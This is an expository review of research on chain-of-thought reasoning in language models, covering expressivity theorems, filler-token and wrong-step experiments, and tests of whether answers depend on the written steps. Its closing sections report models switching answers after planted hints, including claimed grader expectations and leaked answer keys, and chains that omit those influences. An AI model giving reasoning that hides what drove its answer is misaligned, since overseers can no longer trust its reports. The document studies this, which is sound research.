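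There is also a shortcut, because the order of the digits doesn't matter. Attention can take in the whole list at once and find what share of it is 1s. A longer list needs no extra layers, but it does need more precise numbers, since 500 out of 1,001 and 501 out of 1,001 differ by less than a thousandth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision cannot answer the question directly for lists of every length. A transformer can do so if its precision grows slightly with the length of the list.

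For some tasks, nobody knows a shortcut of this kind. One example is following a long list of instructions for rearranging five cards in a row, A B C D E. Swapping the first two gives B A C D E, and then moving the last card to the front gives E B A C D. The same two instructions in the opposite order give A E B C D, so counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough to work out the final row. A model that writes down the new row after each instruction only has to carry out one instruction at a time.

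Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, the models' accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. When the models wrote out steps, they solved the task well, even with few layers.

Writing out the steps helped largely because the models used the written rows during the calculation. Li and colleagues tested whether the benefit came only from the extra information in the training examples, which included the correct intermediate rows. They trained other models to predict the same rows without ever writing one down and reading it back, and these models still could not solve the task well.

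### How many steps make which problems solvable

Theorists describe these limits by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth that may include majority-vote gates and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The class NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does when a circuit repeatedly combines items in pairs. The card problem is among the hardest in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that answer without steps inside TC⁰.

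In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this theory to arithmetic expressions with brackets. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 11, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 10, and (3 + 4) × 2 − 5 becomes 7 × 2 − 5, then 3 − 5, then 9. Each step does one operation and copies the rest.

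They proved that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed number of layers is enough to give the answers directly for expressions of every length, even if the layers get wider as the expressions get longer. But for any maximum length, there is a model with only five layers, and a width that doesn't depend on that length, that reaches every answer by writing the steps. They proved much the same for systems of linear equations, where four layers are enough if the model writes the steps. The direct method fails because some operations have to wait for the results of others, not because there are too many operations, since wide layers can do a great many at once.

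Feng and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory. Three-layer models, each trained on a million worked examples, were almost perfect at both tasks, including equations with five unknowns whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. One model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well with 16 to 18, so it had learned more than its training examples.

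Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of steps:

| Steps for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What the steps add |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing, so the model stays within TC⁰ |
| About log n | 10 | Very little, and no known concrete problem becomes solvable |
| About n | 1,000 | Any task with a fixed number of states, such as tracking the five cards, which have 120 possible orders |
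| About n² | 1,000,000 | Finding whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps of this kind, and no others |

These gains rest on idealised assumptions. Attention has to share its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignore the rest, the model has to rescale its activations in a slightly unusual way, and its precision has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. More recent work such as *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still makes similar assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubt that it is practical to run a large model for as many steps as the last row allows.

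Li and colleagues proved, without relying on growing precision, that a transformer with T steps can imitate any circuit with T gates by computing one gate per step. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the question or from earlier steps, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, 0 or 1, and the model writes that digit. The numbers that mark each position in the text encode the circuit's layout, so the proof allows a different model for each length of question.

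### Where steps help less, and where a few are enough

Writing out steps does not reduce the storage a model needs when there is nothing to calculate. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, considered models that must memorise N questions and their answers. If the parameters have fixed precision, some sets of questions require a number of parameters roughly proportional to N, whether or not the model writes out steps. This is to be expected for something like a telephone directory, where no intermediate result leads from a name to a number.

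Yu and colleagues conclude that writing out steps does not make transformers more capable at every reasoning task, and suggest that it probably has no effect on problems without an explicit algorithm. The first claim follows from their theorem, but the second goes too far, because a problem without a known algorithm may still have parts that a model can work out one after another. They acknowledge that their results neither conflict with the earlier theorems nor follow from them.

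Writing out steps can also help a model compensate for seeing only a little of the preceding text. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits*, studied artificial languages structured like family trees. In one, each family member takes a random colour that differs from its parent's, and the text lists only the youngest generation's colours. If each parent has four children and there are six generations below the founder, the text is 4,096 colours long.

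If each parent has enough children relative to the number of colours, a model that can use only a limited stretch of the preceding text will almost certainly produce a list that no such family could have. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that, without steps, this stretch has to grow in proportion to the length n of the text. A model with a rewritable working memory needs only about log n bits, enough to track the line of descent from the founder to the current position. Transformers that they trained on these languages behaved as the theory predicted.

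This is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's finding that log n steps add very little, because they counted every step a model writes, whereas Gaitonde and colleagues counted only what the model has to keep at any one time.

Most of these theorems show only that some setting of a network's parameters would perform the calculation. Training may never find that setting, as Gaitonde and colleagues point out. The limits on direct answers also apply only to inputs that can grow without end. If one layer were enough to merge card instructions in pairs, a 30-layer model could handle a billion of them in one pass.

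The theorems also do not show that a model uses the steps it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single pass, so it does not need to write out the carry for that sum, though it might depend on written steps for a much longer problem.

### Dots in place of words

In the constructions used to prove these theorems, each written step records a result that a later step needs. But extra tokens could help a model even if they recorded nothing, because each token adds a position where the layers can do more computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the steps with rows of dots.

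In the main task, a model gets a list of codes and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each total. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three codes do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. A model can find such a trio by adding every pair and looking for a third code that brings each digit's total to zero. The pair sums don't depend on each other, so the layers can add 75 and 22 at one dot while they add 75 and 13 at another.

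Pfau and colleagues trained a small model with four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of twelve three-digit codes, it was right every time with filler dots but only 66% of the time without them. The second score is close to guessing, even though the version without dots had five times as much training. On a second task, counting matching pairs, the best scores were 78.7% with no extra tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with real steps.

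They also looked for signs of the calculation in the activations at the dots. They froze most of a trained model and retrained only its final attention layer to answer with fewer dots. The answers improved with more dots, so the activations at the dots apparently held partial results.

Dots cannot replace steps in general. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. A model that uses any reasonable number of dots stays inside TC⁰. Dots can help with the trios because the pairs are independent, but they would not let a model overcome the limits that apply to the cards.

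The models also needed special training to use the dots. Half of their training examples had the pair sums written out in a form that suits working on all the pairs at once. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than models without dots. Training on more natural chains, where later steps depend on earlier ones, generally did not teach the models to use dots either.

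Earlier commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common tests. Some newer models gain a little, without being trained to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised the score of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task called two-fact addition. On the same task, 50 counting tokens raised the score of Kimi K2, another open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. The prompts included five examples with filler. Filler helped only when it came after the question, which makes sense because each position can attend only to earlier text, so filler placed before the question can't be used to process it.

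### Mazes with the wrong steps

It is more troubling if a model gains from wrong steps that look meaningful than if it gains from a row of dots, because a reader could mistake the steps for an explanation. Feng and colleagues had found that small faults in the training steps do little harm. One of their models still scored over 95% on arithmetic after training in which 30% of the examples lacked a step and contained a wrong token. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went much further and trained models on steps from a different problem.

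The task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The steps came from A*, a standard search method. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and it next explores the cell with the lowest total. Whenever the A* program reaches a cell or finishes with one, it prints a line with the cell's position and both numbers. A second program can then check a model's steps line by line, which is hardly possible with steps in ordinary English.

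Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from mazes paired with the correct steps, and others from mazes paired with the steps for a different maze. The models trained on swapped steps did about as well as the others, and better on kinds of maze they had not been trained on.

Models trained with correct steps did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they often wrote invalid steps and then gave a valid route. Further training that rewarded correct routes improved the routes but did not consistently improve the steps, and sometimes made them worse. The length of the steps also had little to do with how much searching a maze required.

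A model can therefore benefit from writing steps that are false for the problem it is solving. The false steps may have acted as filler, or the models may have used them to store information in a form that a reader would not recognise. The theorems don't settle how the steps helped, because they set no limit for mazes of one fixed size. A route is also itself a long sequence of tokens, so the models kept making passes after the steps ended.

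The researchers also trained these models only on mazes, and gave half of them only wrong steps to learn from. A general language model learns from human writing, where "carry 1" usually goes with an actual carry, so it can easily use the phrase in its ordinary sense. The maze results show that steps can be useful without being true, but they are weak evidence about how often general models' steps are false.

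### Steps as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) proposed in *State over Tokens* that written steps are a *state*, which in computing means the information a process needs to continue. They compare a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, leaving only enough time between resets to read the board and add one word. The person would probably write down results to use after the next reset, leave out most of the working, and use private abbreviations that a visitor could misread.

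In symbols, the text grows by the rule

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text after k tokens, M is one pass through the model, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end. Nothing else has to survive from one pass to the next. Programs do keep earlier activations to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, make a similar point about models that write "aha". A person who says this has usually just realised something, but the model's next pass differs from the last only in having one more token to read.

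Levy and colleagues illustrate their idea with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number is the sum of the first number so far times the last, the second times the second-last, and so on, so 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that writes the numbers in order uses all of the first five to get 42, but the rule for combining them does not appear among them.

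The written numbers may also be incomplete, since the program could work out two at a time and write only the second. They may not mean what they seem to, either. The program could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and still answer 42.

The carried 1 that a person pencils in when adding 36 and 59 is a state in this sense. The person needs it to finish the tens column, but it would look the same whether they remembered that 6 and 9 make 15 or counted it out.

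The proposal explains well how steps can be useful and still mislead a reader. It explains less well why the dots help, since they record nothing, though Levy and colleagues do allow that every extra token adds a little capacity.

Levy and colleagues also state outright that the steps are not a faithful explanation, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The studies they cite show that steps often leave out or misrepresent what influenced an answer, not that they always do. A step can both store a result and state it accurately. In the running record of odd and even, each entry is correct about the list so far, and the next entry depends on it. The steps in Feng and colleagues' proofs are also written in ordinary mathematical notation that a reader can follow. Levy and colleagues leave open whether language could serve as both a state and a faithful explanation.

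Reading a step is also an unreliable way to judge how much it contributed. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* when they asked language models to pick out the steps that mattered. A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

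## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

When a person adds 36 and 59 on paper, changing the carried 1 changes the answer. To test whether a language model depends on its written steps in the same way, researchers divide the text into a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer. The prompt can affect the answer through the chain, if the model uses the prompt to write the steps and the steps to produce the answer. It can also affect the answer directly, either instead or at the same time, because the prompt is still in the model's input when the model generates the answer.

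### Sufficient, complete and necessary chains

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require three properties of a faithful chain. It is *sufficient* if it leaves little doubt about the answer, so that the entropy H(A | C) is low. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with 0 for a certain answer and 1 for two equally likely ones. A chain is *complete* if the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who already has the chain:

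I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0

Finally, a chain is *necessary* if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the chain changes the answer.

Suppose a user asks a model for 36 + 59 and mentions that their teacher got 85 in half of the runs and 95 in the other half. Each time, the model writes the usual working, with a carried 1 and a 9 in the tens column, and then answers with the teacher's number. The chain is always the same but the answer is 85 half the time, so H(A | C) is 1 bit. The prompt and chain together determine the answer, so H(A | P, C) is 0. The chain is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out 1 bit that the prompt supplies. It is also unnecessary, because changing the carry would not change the answer.

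The three properties are not quite logically independent under these definitions, although Jia and colleagues say they are. I(P; A | C) can never be larger than H(A | C), so a sufficient chain, which leaves no doubt about the answer, must also be complete. In practice, a chain can still be measured as sufficient without being complete, because they measure sufficiency with a second model that reads the chain. In the teacher example, that second model would be confident of 95 every time, so the chain would seem sufficient even though half of the actual answers contradict it.

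Whether the written steps are necessary has to be tested separately from whether they are sufficient and complete. Stored working is both sufficient and complete, but the answer doesn't depend on it. To discover this, someone would have to change the working and see whether the answer changes.

Even a chain with all three properties can misdescribe the calculation, as when a program writes each Catalan number 10 too high. Tests of dependence can show that a chain affects the answer, but a reader also needs to know whether the steps mean what they seem to mean.

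### Cutting, corrupting and blocking

The easiest way to interfere with a chain is to cut it short and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same as with the full chain, the model did not need the missing steps to reach it. An experimenter can also insert a mistake and see whether it affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues used tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). According to the summary of their results in *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), cutting or corrupting steps can lower accuracy, so at least some of the content seems to matter.

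Paraphrasing the chain changes the wording of the steps but keeps their meaning, which tests whether the answer depends on the exact words. If the answers get worse, the model was probably using something in the original wording that a reader would miss. If the answers stay the same, a hidden code in the wording becomes less likely, but the model may still have taken its answer straight from the prompt.

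Researchers can also block attention inside the network without changing the text. Jia and colleagues prevented the positions where a model generates its answer from attending to the chain, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. A large change should mean that the chain is necessary. Blocking attention to the prompt instead is meant to test whether the chain is complete, but it doesn't fully isolate the written words. The activations at the chain's positions already contain information from the prompt, so they can pass on information that the words don't express, much as a model can keep partial results at a row of dots.

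The test of necessity gave a wrong result when Jia and colleagues tried it on two open models. They used science questions where adding a hint to the prompt had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B's chains acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B should therefore have depended more on its chains, but blocking attention to the chain changed its answers less, probably because the hint is also in the prompt. A model that honestly writes "the hint says B, so B" can still read the hint there and answer B when it cannot attend to the chain.

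They had more success with gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each token's representation would affect the answer. As expected, Qwen3-8B had a larger share of this sensitivity in the chain and a smaller share in the prompt than the model it was compared with. This is a weak test, though, because it ranks only one pair of models. They also restricted the direct route from prompt to answer during training, and report that shortcuts then became more visible in the models' chains.

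### Changing one number in a sum

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University inserted mistakes into additions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They chose sums of two three-digit numbers because the model might be able to do these without steps, so its answer could depend on the written steps or be computed without them. For 111 + 435, the chain of thought goes from 111 + 400 = 511 to 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546, and then gives the sum as 546.

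They put 256 chains into this format, changed one number at a time and looked at what the model wrote next. If 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Averaged over five such steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time.

One step required no arithmetic, because the model only had to repeat the total it had just written. When Kang and colleagues altered that total, the model repeated the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. They concluded that the model had determined at least half of its answers independently of the chain. This goes too far, because "541 + 5" was still in the chain, and the model could have worked out the original total, 546, from that.

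The next experiment let the model continue freely after the mistake. In 60 continuations read by hand, it openly corrected the mistake 73.3% of the time and carried it through to a wrong total only 3.3% of the time. In another 13.3%, it gave the right total against its own steps. One chain for 148 + 753 arrived at 598 + 3 = 601, yet the model gave the correct sum, 901. In the remaining 10%, the model added a step that made the mistake harmless, such as subtracting 325 after a planted 500. These last two groups are the best evidence of after-the-fact steps, since the steps written before the model cancelled or ignored the mistake did not lead to the right total.

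The corrections raise a problem for the whole method, because a model that detects an altered number may stop relying on it. Kang and colleagues tested this on the step that adds the tens. They recorded which earlier tokens the model attended to in 20 other, unaltered sums, then imposed the same attention pattern on a chain with an altered number. The model then followed the alteration 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to change. With attention patterns taken from altered chains, it followed the alteration only 14.7% of the time, so imposing a fixed pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the number.

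A person adding on paper may likewise depend on the 1 she carried, but ignore it if she notices that someone has changed it to a 7. Inserting an obvious mistake can therefore make a chain seem less important than it was in the original calculation. Kang and colleagues found this effect clearly at only one step, and it was weaker at most of the other steps that showed it. The effect is still a good reason not to read the 39.3% as the share of steps that matter.

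### Sub-answers that appear during the chain

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found that answers depended much more on the written steps. They gave models small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the models wrote out the substitutions, reaching B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read the values of A and B from the activations. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe for A was right only 17.9% of the time, and the best probe for B 50.5%. During the chain, probes could read both values almost perfectly. B became readable around the point where the model writes "B = 5", and A only in the last equation. The same order held for eight other models. When a puzzle included a third variable that the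 answer did not require, no probe read its value well.

To check that the model uses these values, the team also ran it on one puzzle and replaced some of its activations with those from a puzzle with a different answer. Replacing activations in the chain could make the model give the other puzzle's answer, while replacing them in the question had little effect. The edits mostly worked where the model had just written something it was about to use. For instance, to change the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the researchers had to edit the activations at that equation or at the one that last stated B's value.

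This is strong evidence that the answer depends on what happens at the chain's positions. It is weaker evidence about the words themselves, because the researchers changed the activations and kept the text fixed. They also picked puzzles that should require steps, and acknowledge that the result may not hold for tasks simple enough to do without steps. A linear probe could also miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated form, so the probe's low accuracy before the chain doesn't entirely rule out an early answer.

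The disagreement with the Brown study may come largely from how each team interfered with the model. Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations for a whole equation at once, while the Brown team put a visibly wrong number into an otherwise correct sum. When the Brown team altered activations in the middle layers, where the model had less chance to adjust, the change also tended to affect the later output.

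### Copying the last line

Garcia identified a different problem with inserting mistakes. Worked solutions in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". An experimenter who corrupts the end of such a solution also corrupts the stated answer, so a model that only copies the last number will get the question wrong. The experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the model depended on the final steps of the calculation.

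Garcia gave these solutions to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Corrupting the last third lowered its accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When he removed only the answer line from the solutions, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76.

He also combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines, using 300 questions for each combination. The model's accuracy was as follows:

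| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered more than the steps, but the steps had some effect. When the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong, the model did not follow the wrong line 40% of the time. In a related test on 200 questions, it answered 58% correctly from the steps alone, compared with 6% from the question alone.

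The position of the wrong answer also matters. At the end of the solution, it misled Qwen 2.5-7B on 59% of questions, but the same kind of statement placed before the question misled it on only 2%. A stronger wrong ending misled it every time. Larger models were less susceptible, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong last line only 1% of the time. The confound is therefore a serious problem for earlier experiments on small models, but may be minor for current large models, which Garcia did not test.

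Removing the line can introduce other problems. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. A more neutral sentence avoided this, but the model's accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from about 61% to 27%. The result for the 3B model is easier to interpret because removing the line hardly changed its accuracy.

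Garcia recommends that researchers who corrupt chains first check that the model needs the chain, note where the chain states the answer, and corrupt each part in turn. This would make the results easier to interpret, but they would still only show how a model reads a finished chain. A model that copies the last line of its own solution had to produce that line first, possibly by calculating step by step.

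### Answers that settle early

To see how an answer develops, researchers stop a model after each step and ask for its answer. Garcia did this with 200 GSM8K questions. Qwen 2.5-3B got 1.5% right before writing any steps, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after finishing the chain. Its correct answers and those of the 7B model mostly depended on later steps, since after the first step the 3B model could answer only 3.5% of the questions it eventually got right, and the 7B model only 4.1%.

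Other researchers have found answers that settle much earlier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a chain, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. They trained a probe on the activations, forced the model to answer at that point, and asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

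On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before a choice appeared in the text. When one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability above 90% as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On the hard questions, predictions from the probe, the forced answers and the text all started near chance and improved together.

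Boppana and colleagues measured this contrast by comparing how quickly the probe and the text reader improved. A score near 0 means they improved at the same rate, so the text kept up with the activations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast, so some of its text seems to have lagged behind the activations even on hard questions.

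They also looked at steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or writes that it has realised something. They write in their abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but their figures show a smaller difference. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions, such steps made up 2% of the text when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. A reconsideration is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but not a reliable sign that the prediction is changing at that moment, because the timing varied between models and sets of questions.

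If an answer is available at the start, the network may have retrieved a stored answer or calculated one while processing the question, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with 36 + 59. Retrieval is the more natural explanation for recall questions, but neither a probe nor a forced answer can distinguish it from calculation.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3-4B give an answer after every sentence of its reasoning on several kinds of task. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. How often the answer changed varied widely between tasks. It almost never changed when the model had to choose a software tool, but it changed at least once in about half of the multiple-choice questions.

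Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a chain, so such questions cannot explain their results. They tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, and measured the model's confidence in its forced answer after each sentence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the *commitment boundary*. For GPT-OSS-20B on one set of maths problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so confidence tended to jump rather than build gradually.

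Where the jump occurred depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the jump, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later abandoned it, so these earlier steps did affect the answer. Chains with abandoned answers were more than twice as long as chains without them.

The researchers also changed numbers before or after the boundary. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before it, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. When they altered half, the figures were 27% and 72%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. That conclusion is too strong, because the model still changed its answer 28% of the time when half of the later numbers were altered. The comparison is also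 uneven, because the model still had the intact early steps when the later ones were corrupt, but had no later steps at all when the early ones were corrupt.

### Reconciling under 5% with about half

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reasoning models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer, at whatever step that happened. This does not contradict Garcia's figure of under 5%, which counts only the correct answers that were available after the first step.

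Both could be true of the same chain. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens in 20 steps and first reaches its answer at token 550. The chain has no answer after the first step, so it adds nothing to Garcia's figure, but 45% of its tokens come after the answer. Garcia's results are close to this example. After three steps, the 3B model was right on 27% of questions, nearly half of its final score.

The tasks and scoring also differ. A school maths problem usually takes several operations, and a model is unlikely to guess its numerical answer. On a question with four options, a random early guess will match the final choice a quarter of the time. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as unchanged even if it was wrong throughout, whereas Garcia counted only correct answers. A high rate of unchanged answers can therefore partly reflect questions on which the chain failed to help.

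The studies also tested different kinds of models. Garcia's were small and had not been trained to write long chains before answering, while the others were reasoning models. Reinforcement learning may encourage a model to keep writing when it already has an answer, because a longer chain doesn't reduce the reward if the reward depends only on the result. Size seems to matter too. On the recall questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, than in smaller models trained to imitate it. A larger model has probably stored more facts and can do more of the work before it writes anything.

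So no single percentage can measure how much of a chain matters. Kudo and colleagues' puzzles and Garcia's word problems both require intermediate results, and in both the answer became available as the model wrote. The answer was available earliest in recall questions and choices between tools, which may require few intermediate results.

### Checking or display

A person who adds 36 and 59 and gets 95 may check her answer by subtracting 59 from 95. Stopping her before the subtraction would not change her answer, but the subtraction is not just for show, because it would have revealed the mistake if she had forgotten the carry and got 85. The steps that follow a model's answer could be useful in the same way.

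Some of the figures for late text cannot rule this out because of how the researchers defined them. Datta and colleagues counted the text after the last change of answer, so by definition nothing in it changed the answer. If a check did find a mistake, it would come before that last change. The text they counted will therefore contain checks that found nothing wrong, along with any steps that were never going to affect the answer.

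Min and colleagues show that stopping a model's reasoning too soon can make it much less accurate. One existing method stops a model when consecutive forced answers agree. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, this removed 90.9% of the tokens but reduced average accuracy on five sets of hard problems from 81.7% to 23.2%. An answer that stays the same for a few steps is often wrong, and the model often corrects it later, so the whole chain is needed to tell which answer is the last.

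The Brown study tested checking more directly by planting mistakes, and GPT-OSS-20B explicitly corrected most of them. Kang and colleagues warn that even an explicit correction may be a rationalisation, if the model already has the right total and produces steps that lead to it. But a person also checks a sum by comparing the written number with one obtained another way. The model detected the mistake and changed its output, however it got the right total.

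Some late text does seem unnecessary. Min and colleagues built a system that detects steps that repeat earlier ones, and stops the model only if its forced answer is also stable and confident. Across five models, it removed 26.2% of the tokens on average without reducing accuracy. If those tokens had contained many checks that corrected wrong answers, accuracy should have fallen. DeepSeek-R1's three passes through the options for "New World Order" look like the same kind of repetition, although one example is not enough to show that they would never have changed its choice.

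Even when later steps are dispensable, they may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared several ways of identifying chains labelled "unfaithful" in existing datasets. One was to check whether the model could give its answer early. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Qwen3, this check scored 0.722 on questions about common misconceptions and 0.695 on logic questions, but only 0.537 and 0.505 on two other sets. An early answer may be a reason to look more closely at a chain, but it is a poor test of whether the chain is faithful.

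## What the written steps leave out

Suppose a pupil hears that the teacher got 85 for 36 + 59, and then writes "6 and 9 make 15, write 5; 3 and 5 make 8; so 85". The answer depends on these steps, because restoring the missing carry would give 95. But the pupil would have carried the 1 without hearing the teacher's answer, and the written steps don't mention that answer. To discover its influence, an examiner has to remove the teacher's remark and see whether the pupil still gets 85, because altering the steps would not reveal it.

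### Planting a hint

Researchers run this test on language models by asking a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, they add a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they attribute the switch to the hint and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

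Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023. In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks, and the chains contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern. The shoppers had similarly praised the quality of the rightmost stockings.

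Reasoning models also leave out hints that changed their answers, though less often. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint in April 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

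In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong option the hint pointed to. Young scored the chains for five of the hints in two ways. One method accepted any chain with telltale words such as "professor" and passed the rest to three judge models. The other used a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer.

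| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by telltale words and three judges | Acknowledged, by the single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
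| Someone broke into the answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's row shows how much the score depends on what counts as an acknowledgment. Nearly every chain passes if a mention is enough, but only about half pass if the professor's opinion has to appear as a reason for the answer. A chain can mention the professor and then give other reasons for the same option.

The models' scores under the stricter judge ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size hardly predicted them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests the score was higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge was more lenient than theirs. A third study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), put R1 at 59% and DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's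 long training in reasoning, at 7%. The gap between the two kinds of model within one study is more informative than any of R1's three scores.

The hint may not have caused some of the switches, and in those cases the chain isn't incomplete for leaving it out. Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it, and a model that is unsure of an answer may change it when anything in the prompt changes. With the hint about an earlier answer, models switched in only 11% of runs, so chance could account for a larger share of the switches in that row.

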